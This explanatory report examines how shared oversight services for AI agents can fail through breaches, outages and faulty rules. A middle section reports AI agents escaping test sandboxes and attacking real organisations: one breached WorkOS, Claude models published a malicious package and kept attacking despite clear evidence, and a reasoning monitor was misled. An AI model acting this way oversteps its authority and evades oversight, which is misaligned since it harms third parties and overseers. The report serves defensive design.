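The bank's own payment system lists every refund, so the bank could compare that list with the supplier's log each day. A refund without a matching approval would suggest that an agent had bypassed the engine or that someone had removed an entry. An approved refund of $700 would suggest that someone had changed the limit. The bank should keep a dated copy of its rules outside the supplier's service so that it can tell an unauthorised change from one of its own. It could also enforce the most important limits in the payment system itself, so that changing a rule at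 the supplier wouldn't lift them.

The bank could also test the engine regularly by requesting a $700 refund to a dummy account, which the engine should refuse. An approval would be a clear warning, but a refusal would be weaker evidence that the rules are intact, because an intruder might have loosened them only for certain accounts.

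## What do earlier cloud breaches suggest, and where does the comparison fail?

Cloud providers were separating different companies' data years before anyone rented oversight for AI agents, and investigators have documented some of those providers' failures in more detail than any breach of an oversight service. The best-documented case is the 2023 theft of the Microsoft signing key.

### One stolen key and 22 organisations

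In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and into 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US government body that studied major cyberattacks, describes the group as spies with ties to China.

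When someone signs in to a Microsoft mailbox, Microsoft's identity system issues a token and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and then accepts the name on the token. Storm-0558 had one of the signing keys, so it could sign its own tokens and didn't need anyone's password.

The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But staff still replaced keys by hand in the consumer sign-in system, which was more than 20 years old, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It had no alert to tell staff that an active key was getting old.

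Even so, the key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Customers had asked for a single place to look up the valid keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided one without properly updating the software that had to tell the two kinds of key apart, so the mail service accepted a consumer key for a business account. Together, the two faults meant the key could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

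The group could therefore have done far more than the number of victims implies. Microsoft thinks it limited itself to a few targets partly to avoid detection. The Drift thefts suggest that thieves who want money may show less restraint.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It saw something odd on 15 June, and the next day an alert that its security team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had given false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft, which then identified the other 21 organisations affected. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had.

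Microsoft notified the Commerce Department on 23 June. It turned on the fuller log for the department, but that log recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft first said the group had accessed Commerce's data on 21 June, but later logs put the date at 6 June. The review's own dates are also slightly inconsistent. It says Microsoft disabled the stolen key on 24 June but did not discover that the group was using it until about 26 June.

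Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the group got the key and hadn't confirmed any of them when the board finished its work. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file a computer saves when it fails. By November it had told the board that this statement was inaccurate, because it had found no crash dump containing the key. It corrected the statement in March 2024. The board called the intrusion preventable, partly because other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

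The most useful lesson for the bank is that it needs a log of every access to its traces and rules, including access by the supplier's own systems, and that the supplier has to start keeping this log before anything goes wrong. CISA's tests showed that Storm-0558 couldn't have read the mail without leaving entries in the log that the State Department used. Someone also has to monitor the log. The State Department had three years' experience of building alerts for this, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that smaller organisations would struggle to do the same.

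### Database keys that outlived the repair

Cosmos DB is a Microsoft database service that companies use to store records such as prescriptions and online orders. In the summer of 2021, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a way to obtain other customers' database keys. Wiz's *ChaosDB* reports that the keys gave them access to the databases of several thousand customers, including many of the largest US companies.

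The fault was in a "notebook" feature for exploring and charting data. Microsoft had added it in 2019 and turned it on automatically for every database in February 2021. Configuration mistakes let someone using one customer's notebook get into other customers' notebooks and take those customers' keys. Each key was long-lived and let its holder read, change or delete everything in the account.

A customer could be exposed without ever opening a notebook. Microsoft automatically turned the feature off if a customer didn't use it in the first three days, but a key stolen before then would still work.

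Microsoft disabled the feature within 48 hours of the report, but any keys already taken would still work until customers replaced them. Microsoft told more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers to do so. That figure covers only customers exposed during the week or so of Wiz's research. Wiz believed many more were at risk, because the fault had been open for at least several months and possibly years.

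*Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, recommended reviewing all past activity on Cosmos DB accounts. It also noted that customers using one version of Cosmos DB could disable the account keys and give people and programs individual permissions instead.

In the later *How secure is your public cloud?*, Wiz says it reported the weakness before hackers could exploit it. The original account doesn't establish that, because if the fault was open for months, someone else could have found it before Wiz did. Neither account describes any misuse.

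The bank may still be at risk after a supplier announces a fix. If the flaw exposed keys, the bank has to replace them, as Braintrust's customers did in 2026. The bank should also ask whether new features are on by default. If an oversight supplier switched on an AI assistant for every tenant's traces, it would be making much the same choice Microsoft made with notebooks, and the bank might not know there was anything to turn off.

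### A token that ignored the customer's rules

In July 2025, a security researcher found a flaw in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, that could have given an outsider control of nearly every customer's tenant. According to the researcher's account, *One Token to rule them all* (2025), Microsoft's services use internal credentials called actor tokens when one service acts for a user at another. An old interface for managing Entra accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from.

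With a token from a test tenant, the researcher could have acted as any user in any other tenant, including a Global Administrator, who can change almost anything there. Tenants in Microsoft's national clouds, which use their own signing keys, were probably exceptions. The researcher tried the steps only in tenants where they had permission.

Customers could not have protected themselves by being more careful. The tokens bypassed Conditional Access, the feature companies use to restrict who can sign in and under what conditions, and no other setting would have blocked them.

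Logging was worse than in the Storm-0558 case, where customers could pay for better logs. Issuing an actor token created no record. The old interface also didn't log reads, so an intruder could have copied user details, permissions and some keys for encrypted computers without leaving a trace. Changes usually created a log entry, but anyone who didn't know what to look for would have thought a real administrator had made them.

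The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft released a worldwide fix on 17 July. On 6 August it added limits on who could request these tokens for the old interface. It issued a catalogue number, CVE-2025-55241, on 4 September. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. This is somewhat reassuring, but customers can't check it because they have no record of who read their data.

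The fix also left actor tokens in use inside Microsoft. The company had published plans to remove such practices, but as of September 2025 it hadn't said how many of its services still relied on them.

Entra now manages agents' identities as well as people's, so a similar flaw today could let an outsider widen an agent's access or restore an agent that the bank had shut off. The bank should ask its suppliers whether the restrictions it sets also apply to the suppliers' internal credentials. If they don't, the bank's settings offer no protection against such a flaw.

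### What the three cases have in common

| | Storm-0558 | ChaosDB | Actor tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty component | Consumer sign-in system over 20 years old, and newer software that confused two kinds of key | Feature added in 2019 | Old management interface |
| Credential | One signing key for essentially any mailbox | A separate key for each customer | Internal tokens usable in nearly any tenant |
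| Failed check | Whether the key was for consumer or business accounts | Whether a user could enter another customer's notebook | Which tenant the token came from |
| Customers' logs | Detailed only with a premium licence | CERT-EU advised reviewing past activity | None for reading |
| Who found it | A customer | Outside researchers | An outside researcher |
| Known misuse | Yes | None in Wiz's accounts | None that Microsoft detected |

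Old technology contributed to two of the cases, but a fairly new feature caused ChaosDB, and LangSmith's leaked service credential also came from a new product. A supplier therefore can't rely on replacing its oldest systems to prevent such failures.

A single internal credential that works for every customer is more worrying than separate keys for each customer. But separate keys are not enough if one fault exposes thousands of them, as ChaosDB showed. They do let each customer replace its own key without waiting for the others.

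People outside the supplier found all three problems. Published cases tend to be ones that outsiders found, but the Storm-0558 intrusion was already under way when the State Department found it, so Microsoft had missed an actual attack.

All three cases also come from Microsoft. Its services are an obvious target for researchers and spies, so the cases don't prove that its competitors are safer. In 2021 Wiz described flaws in three AWS services that had let anyone read or write in other customers' accounts.

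### How often cloud isolation fails

Wiz later created PEACH, a method for reviewing how well a cloud service separates its tenants. *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* says that Wiz researchers and others had found several cross-tenant flaws in the previous year and a half. Wiz names four such flaws on the project's website: ChaosDB, ExtraReplica, AttachMe and Hell's Keychain.

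Several flaws in 18 months show that these weren't freak accidents, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them, just as we can't from the agent platform cases.

There is also a public list of cloud flaws, Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database*, to which anyone can contribute. It attributes the need for such a list to the shortage of CVE numbers for hosted services, which the Cyber Safety Review Board also criticised, and to the lack of a common way to rate mistakes or notify customers. But the list covers security mistakes of all kinds, so its total would overstate the number of known isolation failures, and it would miss any failures that nobody had published.

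Known attacks are much rarer than known flaws. Storm-0558 is the only one of the three main cases with a confirmed intruder, and Wiz says the flaws behind PEACH "could have" exposed customers' data. Attackers may prefer easier methods. The thieves who poisoned LiteLLM, for example, collected many companies' keys without needing a flaw in any supplier's isolation.

Some attacks have probably gone unnoticed, though, and nothing here shows how many. If the State Department hadn't bought the premium log and written its own alert, Storm-0558 might have kept its access for much longer. An attacker who used actor tokens only to read data would have been even harder for a victim to detect.

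In its PEACH method, Wiz also recommends reviewing isolation regularly, and before every major release, to prevent "isolation drift". A single inspection would miss this drift, which happens when developers build something slightly different from the design or add functions that the design never considered. The notebook feature in Cosmos DB is an example. Agent platforms are adding features quickly, so last year's audit of the bank's monitoring supplier may not cover the part that fails this year.

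### Does longer experience make a service safer?

Large cloud providers have had far more time than agent platforms to find and fix weaknesses in their isolation. Microsoft also had a strong reason to improve after 2023, and Joyce (2024), a board member writing in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, said it had made a significant effort to remove outdated technology and strengthen its basic security.

The actor token flaw followed in July of the next year, and then another flaw in Cosmos DB. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes how the company's researchers could have reached every database in the service, whereas the 2021 flaw exposed those of several thousand customers. Some databases in the service belonged to Microsoft and stored data for Entra, Teams and Copilot.

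Cosmos DB has a gateway that runs customers' queries. To reach each customer's database, the gateway used a signing key that could retrieve any account's database key, in any region. A weakness in one type of query let a customer run their own code on the gateway and obtain the signing key. The gateway also enforced customers' network restrictions, so even databases closed to the public internet were exposed.

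An agent gateway can likewise both hold keys and enforce the limits on their use, so whoever takes it over gets the keys and can switch off the limits. CosmosEscape is therefore a closer comparison for shared oversight than a stolen email key.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft closed the entry point two days later. But removing the master key required moving the service to a new design, and Microsoft completed the move across all regions only in July 2026. When a supplier says it fixed a flaw "within 48 hours", the bank should ask whether it also removed the credential that made the flaw so serious.

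Microsoft reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorised activity apart from Wiz's tests. It also tested for similar weaknesses and found none. A small supplier might not have the logs or the staff for such a review, or the money for an eight-month redesign.

Small suppliers have some advantages. They have less old software to maintain, and LangChain fixed both of LangSmith's cross-tenant flaws on the day it heard about them. But if Microsoft still had a master key for a major database service in 2025, the bank shouldn't assume that a start-up doesn't have one.

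An early version of Atlas, Wiz's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, helped with the CosmosEscape research. AI may help suppliers find old weaknesses sooner, but attackers can use similar tools. A young service might therefore have less time than the big cloud providers had to learn from its mistakes before attackers exploit them.

### A mailbox only holds what people wrote

Storm-0558 used its access to read email. An intruder in an oversight service might also change what the bank's agents are allowed to do, and people often give this as the main reason agents make a breach worse.

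The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. ChaosDB gave the researchers who found it the ability to change and delete data, and an attacker with actor tokens could have created new administrators. If the bank had kept its account balances in Cosmos DB, an intruder could have used ChaosDB to alter them without involving an agent.

With agents, though, an intruder can cause harm through the victim's own software. If the intruder raised the bank's refund limit, the complaints agent would pay larger false claims under its own valid credential, and the intruder wouldn't need to access the system again.

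That would also defeat the kind of alert that caught Storm-0558. The State Department's alerts flagged unusual programs opening mailboxes, or familiar ones behaving abnormally. In the refund example, the agent uses the same tool as the day before, and only the amounts change. The bank would need alerts on the size and number of refunds as well as on who issues them.

The stolen data may differ too. Traces are richer than most business records, but they aren't always more sensitive than email. The mailboxes of US officials preparing for talks in Beijing were probably worth more to a spy than any refund record. The bigger difference is that a trace can help a thief break into something else, as Cursor's old traces did.

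### When the intruder is an agent

Cloud providers have long had to plan for dishonest customers and for outsiders using stolen accounts. An honest customer's AI agent might also attack the service, against the customer's wishes. Several incidents in 2026 make this more plausible, although none is quite an example of it.

WorkOS supplies sign-in, permissions and audit logs for other companies' software, including AI agents. On 30 October 2026, it noticed a very large number of requests to a tool its sales staff used to look up customers. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) says that the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from an isolated test environment, where an outside security researcher had been measuring its hacking ability with a framework called ARTEX.

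The agent first got into the tool on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. The tool combined data from several systems, so the agent obtained contact details, account histories, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls and support conversations. The agent also got information about how customers used WorkOS products. WorkOS says the incident affected only sales and support data, and an independent forensics firm confirmed this.

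The weaknesses were ordinary. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool, which accepted a predictable credential meant for developers and did not limit the rate of requests. WorkOS's monitoring missed the intrusion for five days, until an employee noticed heavy use of a connected system. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a better-protected platform, but not this one. The report on Storm-0558 had also described an old component, a bad credential and poor detection.

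The researcher contacted WorkOS after it published its first notice, and the forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. This is good evidence that the researcher's agent was responsible. The claim that the researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody is harder to verify. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that neither side has explained publicly how the agent escaped and that WorkOS hasn't said how many of its customers the breach affected. WorkOS now uses ARTEX to test its own systems.

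The agent didn't belong to a WorkOS customer, and it reached a sales tool, not the service that controls sign-in. So the incident shows that an agent can break into an identity supplier by accident, but it isn't a case of an agent attacking the service that oversees it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

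Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the repository that also carried the poisoned LiteLLM releases. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. To get that far, it had needed an email account, and when it couldn't pay for the phone number needed to open one, it found a free provider that didn't require a number.

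Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, when it thought they were closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. They tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

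Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When replays included clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. So clear limits on an agent's authority can help, at least with some models.

Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, though it doesn't say in how many of those runs a model could have reached an outside system. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

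Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. It thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. That sounds reasonable for an agent that handles refunds, but Anthropic admits that it saw no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release.

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. An agent can evidently mislead an AI overseer without attacking it or even trying to deceive it. A policy engine that compares a refund with a written limit doesn't have this weakness.

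OpenAI's models caused a similar incident involving a shared service. While working on ExploitGym, a test that asks models to write attacks for known vulnerabilities, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They launched part of the attack from a sandbox, an isolated space for running code, on the cloud platform Modal. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, who said that a customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way". If so, the separation between Modal's customers held, and the models used one customer's mistake to attack Hugging Face.

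The bank's agent is in closer contact with its overseer than any of these agents were with their targets. It sends requests to the gateway all day, and the policy engine sometimes refuses them. A reckless agent might look for a way around a refusal. If it found a flaw in the shared service, it could gain access to the airline's data without anyone at the bank intending it. This is speculation based on how the models behaved in hacking tests, but a supplier can prepare for it at fairly low cost.

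Wiz recommends treating everything a tenant controls as untrusted and keeping powerful credentials out of the tenant's reach. For an oversight service, this has to include the agents of customers with a perfect record, since a contract with the bank doesn't restrain an agent acting against the bank's wishes. The supplier should also tell the bank promptly if the bank's agent starts probing the service, because the bank may not have noticed.

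## What happens to the agents when the shared service stops or ships a faulty rule?

An outage at the supplier can leave its customers' agents without oversight for an afternoon, even if no intruder gets in. Suppose the policy engine that the bank and the airline both rent crashes. The enforcement point keeps receiving refund requests but gets no answers from the engine. If the enforcement point fails open, it allows the $40 refund, but also the $700 refund and the refund to a frozen account. If it fails closed, it blocks every refund, including the one for the customer whom the bank charged twice.

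Suppose the bank receives 1,000 refund requests during the outage, and the engine would normally refuse 50 of them, averaging $600 each. Failing open could cost the bank $30,000, some of which it might recover later. Failing closed keeps 950 customers waiting for money the bank owes them. A bank could reasonably choose either, though failing open would be much worse if fraudsters learned of the outage while it lasted.

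### Why the right answer depends on the action

Failing closed sounds like the cautious choice, and for large payments it usually is. But blocking an action can do harm too.

| Action during the outage | If the agent acts without a check | If the enforcement point blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an account's history | Little added risk, if the bank's own systems limit the agent's access | The agent can't answer most complaints |
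| Refund $40 | The bank may lose $40 | A customer waits |
| Refund $700 | The bank may lose $700 | A customer waits, or an employee decides |
| Freeze a card that a customer reports stolen | A few customers lose the use of a card by mistake | The thief keeps spending |
| Email account records to an outside address | The bank can't get the records back | A reply arrives late |

The bank would probably let lookups and card freezes continue, allow small refunds up to some total, and stop everything else. The airline might care most about rebooking stranded passengers. A supplier with one setting for all customers can't give both what they need.

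Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can have an outside security service check each tool call before it runs. The service must respond within one second. If it is late or returns an error, the call goes ahead by default, though an administrator can choose to block it instead, according to Microsoft's documentation for a preview version. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, a manual for one such service, confirms that the customer's chosen setting applies when a response is late.

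Administrators apply these settings to whole environments, each of which can hold many agents. The same setting therefore covers both lookups and refunds, but the bank could put its refund agent in a separate environment and set that one to block. One second is a tight deadline, and a security service too slow to meet it has the same effect as one that has crashed.

Anthropic made a different choice for Claude Code, its coding agent. In "auto mode", a second AI model judges the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. If that model is overloaded, Claude Code blocks the action. Anthropic's *Error reference* says that reading, searching and editing files in the agent's working folder skip the check, so they continue during an outage. If the conversation is too long for the second model to read, Claude Code asks the user instead, or ends the run if no user is present.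 This design is better than treating every action and failure the same way, although the list of exempt actions suits programmers and a bank would need a different one.

Defaults matter because some customers never change them. Auto mode is now the default on four of Anthropic's plans, so many agents depend on the same check. Checks that interrupt work also tempt people to switch them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If a supplier's check fails closed too often, customers may therefore turn it off and have no check at all. If the check fails open, nobody may notice, as happened with the sign-in check on METR's exposed server.

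### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

The best-documented failure of a shared policy check happened at Google, whose incident report is reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google's Service Control software checks requests to its cloud services against policies, including each customer's usage quotas. It runs separately in each region and reads the policies from a database there, but Google copies policy changes to all the regional databases almost instantly.

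On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control for extra quota checks. It released the new code one region at a time and saw no problem, because the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, somebody made such a change. The new policy contained unintended blank fields, and it reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it tried to use the blank fields, and crashed again each time it restarted. Having a separate copy in every region didn't help, because all the copies ran the same code on the same data.

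Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The new code had a "red button" to turn it off, which was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central-1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some Google products took longer. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status page, lists the whole incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes.

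Customers had trouble finding out what was happening. Google's status page ran on the systems that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it at the same time. Ventrata, which reprinted the report, first told its own customers that its systems were operational. Eighteen minutes later, it reported that the outage was affecting checkout orders and payments.

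Google named several missing safeguards. The code didn't handle the error and had no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn the feature on gradually, starting with its own internal projects. Google says that with a flag, it would have caught the fault before it reached customers. Service Control also didn't use randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random and increasing time before retrying, so that they don't all retry at once.

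Google promised to fix these and to roll out policy data in steps, with time to detect problems. It also promised to make Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through if a check breaks. That makes sense for quotas, since a customer who exceeds one for an hour mostly just uses extra capacity. Failing open would be a bad choice for a check on whether a caller is allowed to act at all, and Google didn't specify which checks it meant.

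BTW Media points out that the fault didn't directly affect computing resources customers already had running. Only new requests needed Google's approval. Agents benefit less from this, because under a policy engine every tool call is a new request.

### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs on customers' computers and receives frequent detection rules from the company. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a rule that crashed Windows. The rule required the software to read a 21st item of data, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier rules of this type had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software had never tried to read it. The program that checked new rules treated all 21 items as present.

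CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but customers still had to repair the ones that had crashed, at first by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), about 99% of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days later. Recovery should be faster for a hosted policy engine, because the supplier can restore the rules on its own servers. Enforcement software on the bank's machines could be as slow to repair as Falcon was.

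Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. One of its features scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers use the scores to block bots. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed its database permissions as part of an effort to stop one user's bad query from affecting others. The change added duplicate entries to the feature's data file. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 entries, compared with about 60 in normal use, and it crashed when the file exceeded the limit, so websites returned errors. Cloudflare (2025) says the file had doubled in size, which doesn't quite match these figures, because doubling 60 entries gives only 120.

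The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. InfoQ (2026) puts the main disruption at about two hours and ten minutes, but Cloudflare's timeline shows just over three hours. Diagnosis was slow partly because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes and at first sometimes produced a good one. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack.

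Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used that score to block bots would have turned away many real people. The bank could have the opposite problem and let harmful requests through. If one of its rules relies on a score for attempts to manipulate the agent, and a broken filter scores everything as harmless, the policy engine will approve refunds as usual and report no error.

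Most customers also couldn't sign in to Cloudflare's dashboard, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was down. The bank has to decide before an outage whether to fail open or closed, because it may not be able to reach the setting during one.

### Outages at agent gateways in 2026

OpenRouter's gateway failed twice in February 2026, for 38 minutes on the 17th and 35 minutes on the 19th. The gateway checks each customer's key against a temporary copy of its records, called a cache, which an outside supplier provides. The cache lost its connections and then came back empty, so every request needed a look-up in the main database, which couldn't handle the load. About 20% of requests failed at first, rising to 80–90% on the 17th.

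This system failed closed and showed customers a misleading message, "User not found", so some spent time checking valid keys. OpenRouter (2026) says it also misdiagnosed the first outage, blaming a simultaneous attack that flooded it with traffic, so it still hadn't fixed the real cause two days later. It now refills the cache in a controlled way and, when it can't check a key, reports that the service is unavailable.

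Vercel's AI gateway also had elevated error rates for more than four hours on 11 February, according to Pingoru's *Elevated Error Rate on AI Gateway in cle1 and fra1* (2026). No supplier appears to have published a comparable report about a hosted policy engine for agents, perhaps only because these services are new.

Microsoft's outage of 12 November was far larger. Microsoft (2026) blames a Windows defect that made the gateway servers for its email service stop responding under heavy load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. More than 80% of the affected servers became unresponsive, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 24 hours.

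The affected services included Microsoft 365 Copilot, the security service Defender and the compliance service Purview. Defender is one of the services that can judge tool calls for Copilot Studio. Microsoft's report doesn't say that those judgements failed in November, but if they had, agents on the default setting would have carried on without them.

### When one customer's traffic delays another's

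A shared engine can miss a deadline without crashing. For example, it might be able to check 1,000 requests a second, while the bank sends 50. If a storm cancels hundreds of flights and the airline's agents start sending 2,000 requests a second, the queue grows by 1,050 requests every second. After about one second, each new request from the bank waits more than a second for its answer, and after a minute, it waits more than a minute. If the bank's enforcement point fails open after one second, the airline's surge causes the bank's refunds to go through unchecked.

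If the supplier sets a quota of 500 checks a second for the airline, no queue forms and the bank notices nothing. But the engine then turns away three quarters of the airline's requests during the worst hour of its year. The supplier could let customers exceed their quotas when there is spare capacity, or sell the airline a higher limit. It also has to keep the total of all quotas within what the engine can handle, or accept the risk that many customers will be busy at once. Anthropic's error messages for Claude Code use one code when a customer has reached its own limit and another when the service is short of capacity for everyone.

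Counting requests isn't enough when some take much more work than others. In July 2026, three functions that list the available AI models became so slow at Aptible (2026), another gateway supplier, that requests to all its other functions queued behind them. LiteLLM describes a related problem in its own gateway, where one request for a usage report can scan millions of rows. When the same process handles reports and live traffic, a slow report delays the agents' requests. LiteLLM now lets customers run the two separately. In a shared gateway that doesn't separate them, an airline manager's spending report could delay the bank's refunds.

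Retries make overload worse. Claude Code retries a failed request up to 10 times, so one request can become 11. It waits longer before each retry, which spreads out the load. Agents that don't do this could keep an overloaded engine from recovering, much as copies of Service Control overloaded Google's database when they restarted.

### Releasing rules in stages

Google, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare all staged some releases, sending a change to a small group before everyone else. Google had introduced its new code region by region. CrowdStrike staged new versions of its software and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually. But Google's policy entry, CrowdStrike's detection rule and Cloudflare's bot file each went out widely at once, because the companies treated them as data that had to be distributed quickly. A policy engine's rules are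 the same kind of data.

All three companies have since extended staged releases to such changes or promised to. Cloudflare now releases most internal settings in steps and reverses them automatically if errors rise. For one of its main systems, it starts with non-paying customers and moves most slowly with the most critical ones. This protects paying customers by exposing free ones to faults first. An oversight supplier that does the same should tell its tenants who receives changes first.

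Releasing a rule in stages delays it for most tenants. If a supplier sends the rule to 1% of tenants, waits two hours, sends it to 10% and waits another two, the rest get it four hours late. Four hours is a long time if the rule blocks a tool that attackers are already exploiting. The pressure to skip stages is also growing. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that companies are racing to patch weaknesses found by AI tools, and that this rush can itself cause glitches.

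Providers could release urgent rules in short stages rather than to all customers at once. Google's engineers responded within two minutes of the first crashes, and Cloudflare's automatic tests detected errors within three minutes. Even a ten-minute trial on 1% of customers would probably have prevented most of the damage in both cases.

A trial catches crashes better than wrong decisions. A rule that accidentally permits $5,000 refunds produces no errors, and the first tenants to get it may not request such a refund for days. Before new rules take effect, the supplier could run them alongside the old ones and compare their decisions. Faults triggered only by a rare combination of events can still get through. Microsoft's defect arrived in a July update but caused no outage until November.

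### Keeping the last good rules

The enforcement point can also keep a copy of the last rules that worked and use it when the engine fails or sends something unreadable. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and now tries it before failing open or closed. The bank's $40 refund would still go through, and the $700 refund would still fail. This requires the enforcement point to have software that can apply the rules by itself, which is possible with an open-source language such as Cedar.

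The main drawback is that urgent bans arrive late. Suppose the enforcement point loses contact with the engine at 9:55, and the bank discovers a fraud at 10:00 and bans all refunds. The enforcement point keeps allowing refunds under the old rules until the connection returns. It also keeps accepting any agent the bank has just shut off. The bank can limit this by making the copy expire after, say, 15 minutes, but then the copy wouldn't have lasted through either of OpenRouter's outages, let alone Cloudflare's. A separate off switch at the payment system avoids this trade-off for the most urgent bans.

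Saved rules also lack up-to-date totals. If the bank caps refunds at $10,000 a day and has three enforcement points, each might allow the full remaining amount while cut off from the engine. Dividing the remaining budget among them in advance would prevent this, but the bank would then refuse some legitimate refunds.

The method depends on recognising a bad update. A file that is too large or unreadable is easy to reject, but a blank one can look like a valid instruction. In February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every address of a certain type and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers stopped it. With an empty rule set, Cedar would refuse everything, whereas Microsoft's toolkit would allow everything. The enforcement point should reject an unexpectedly empty rule set and keep the previous one.

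### A local default

When the saved rules expire, the bank can fall back on a small set of its own rules, which its machines apply only during an outage. These might allow lookups and card freezes, permit refunds of up to $50 until the total reaches $2,000, and hold everything else for an employee. The bank can then treat each type of action differently, which a supplier's single setting doesn't allow.

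The bank then has two sets of rules to maintain, and the emergency set can go out of date without anyone noticing. It also needs employees who can handle the held requests, possibly at night. An attacker has a reason to cause an outage if the emergency rules are looser than the normal ones, so the emergency rules should be stricter wherever the bank can tolerate it.

People improvise when they have no plan for an outage. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including who had approved emergency changes and whether a temporary workaround had become permanent. An employee might connect the complaints agent directly to the payment system to clear a backlog, then forget to disconnect it. The bank's machines should keep their own log of what they allow during an outage, so staff can later check any refunds against the normal rules.

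The bank also has to practise for an outage. Cloudflare held a drill for more than 200 staff in April 2026, after finding that its security tools could lock engineers out of the systems they needed to repair. The bank could disconnect a test copy of its refund agent from the policy engine and see which refunds still go through.

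## What can leak or go wrong without any break-in?

A shared service can also cause harm when nobody has broken in, the access checks work and nothing is down. The causes are features that suppliers add to save money or catch more attacks.

### When a fast reply gives something away

An AI model has to process a whole prompt before it can start its reply. When many prompts begin with the same text, the service can save the intermediate results for that text and reuse them, which is called prompt caching. The reply starts sooner and costs less, with OpenAI discounting reused text by up to 95%.

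A prompt cache speeds up a reply only when the new prompt starts with exactly the same text as an earlier one. If customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply therefore suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

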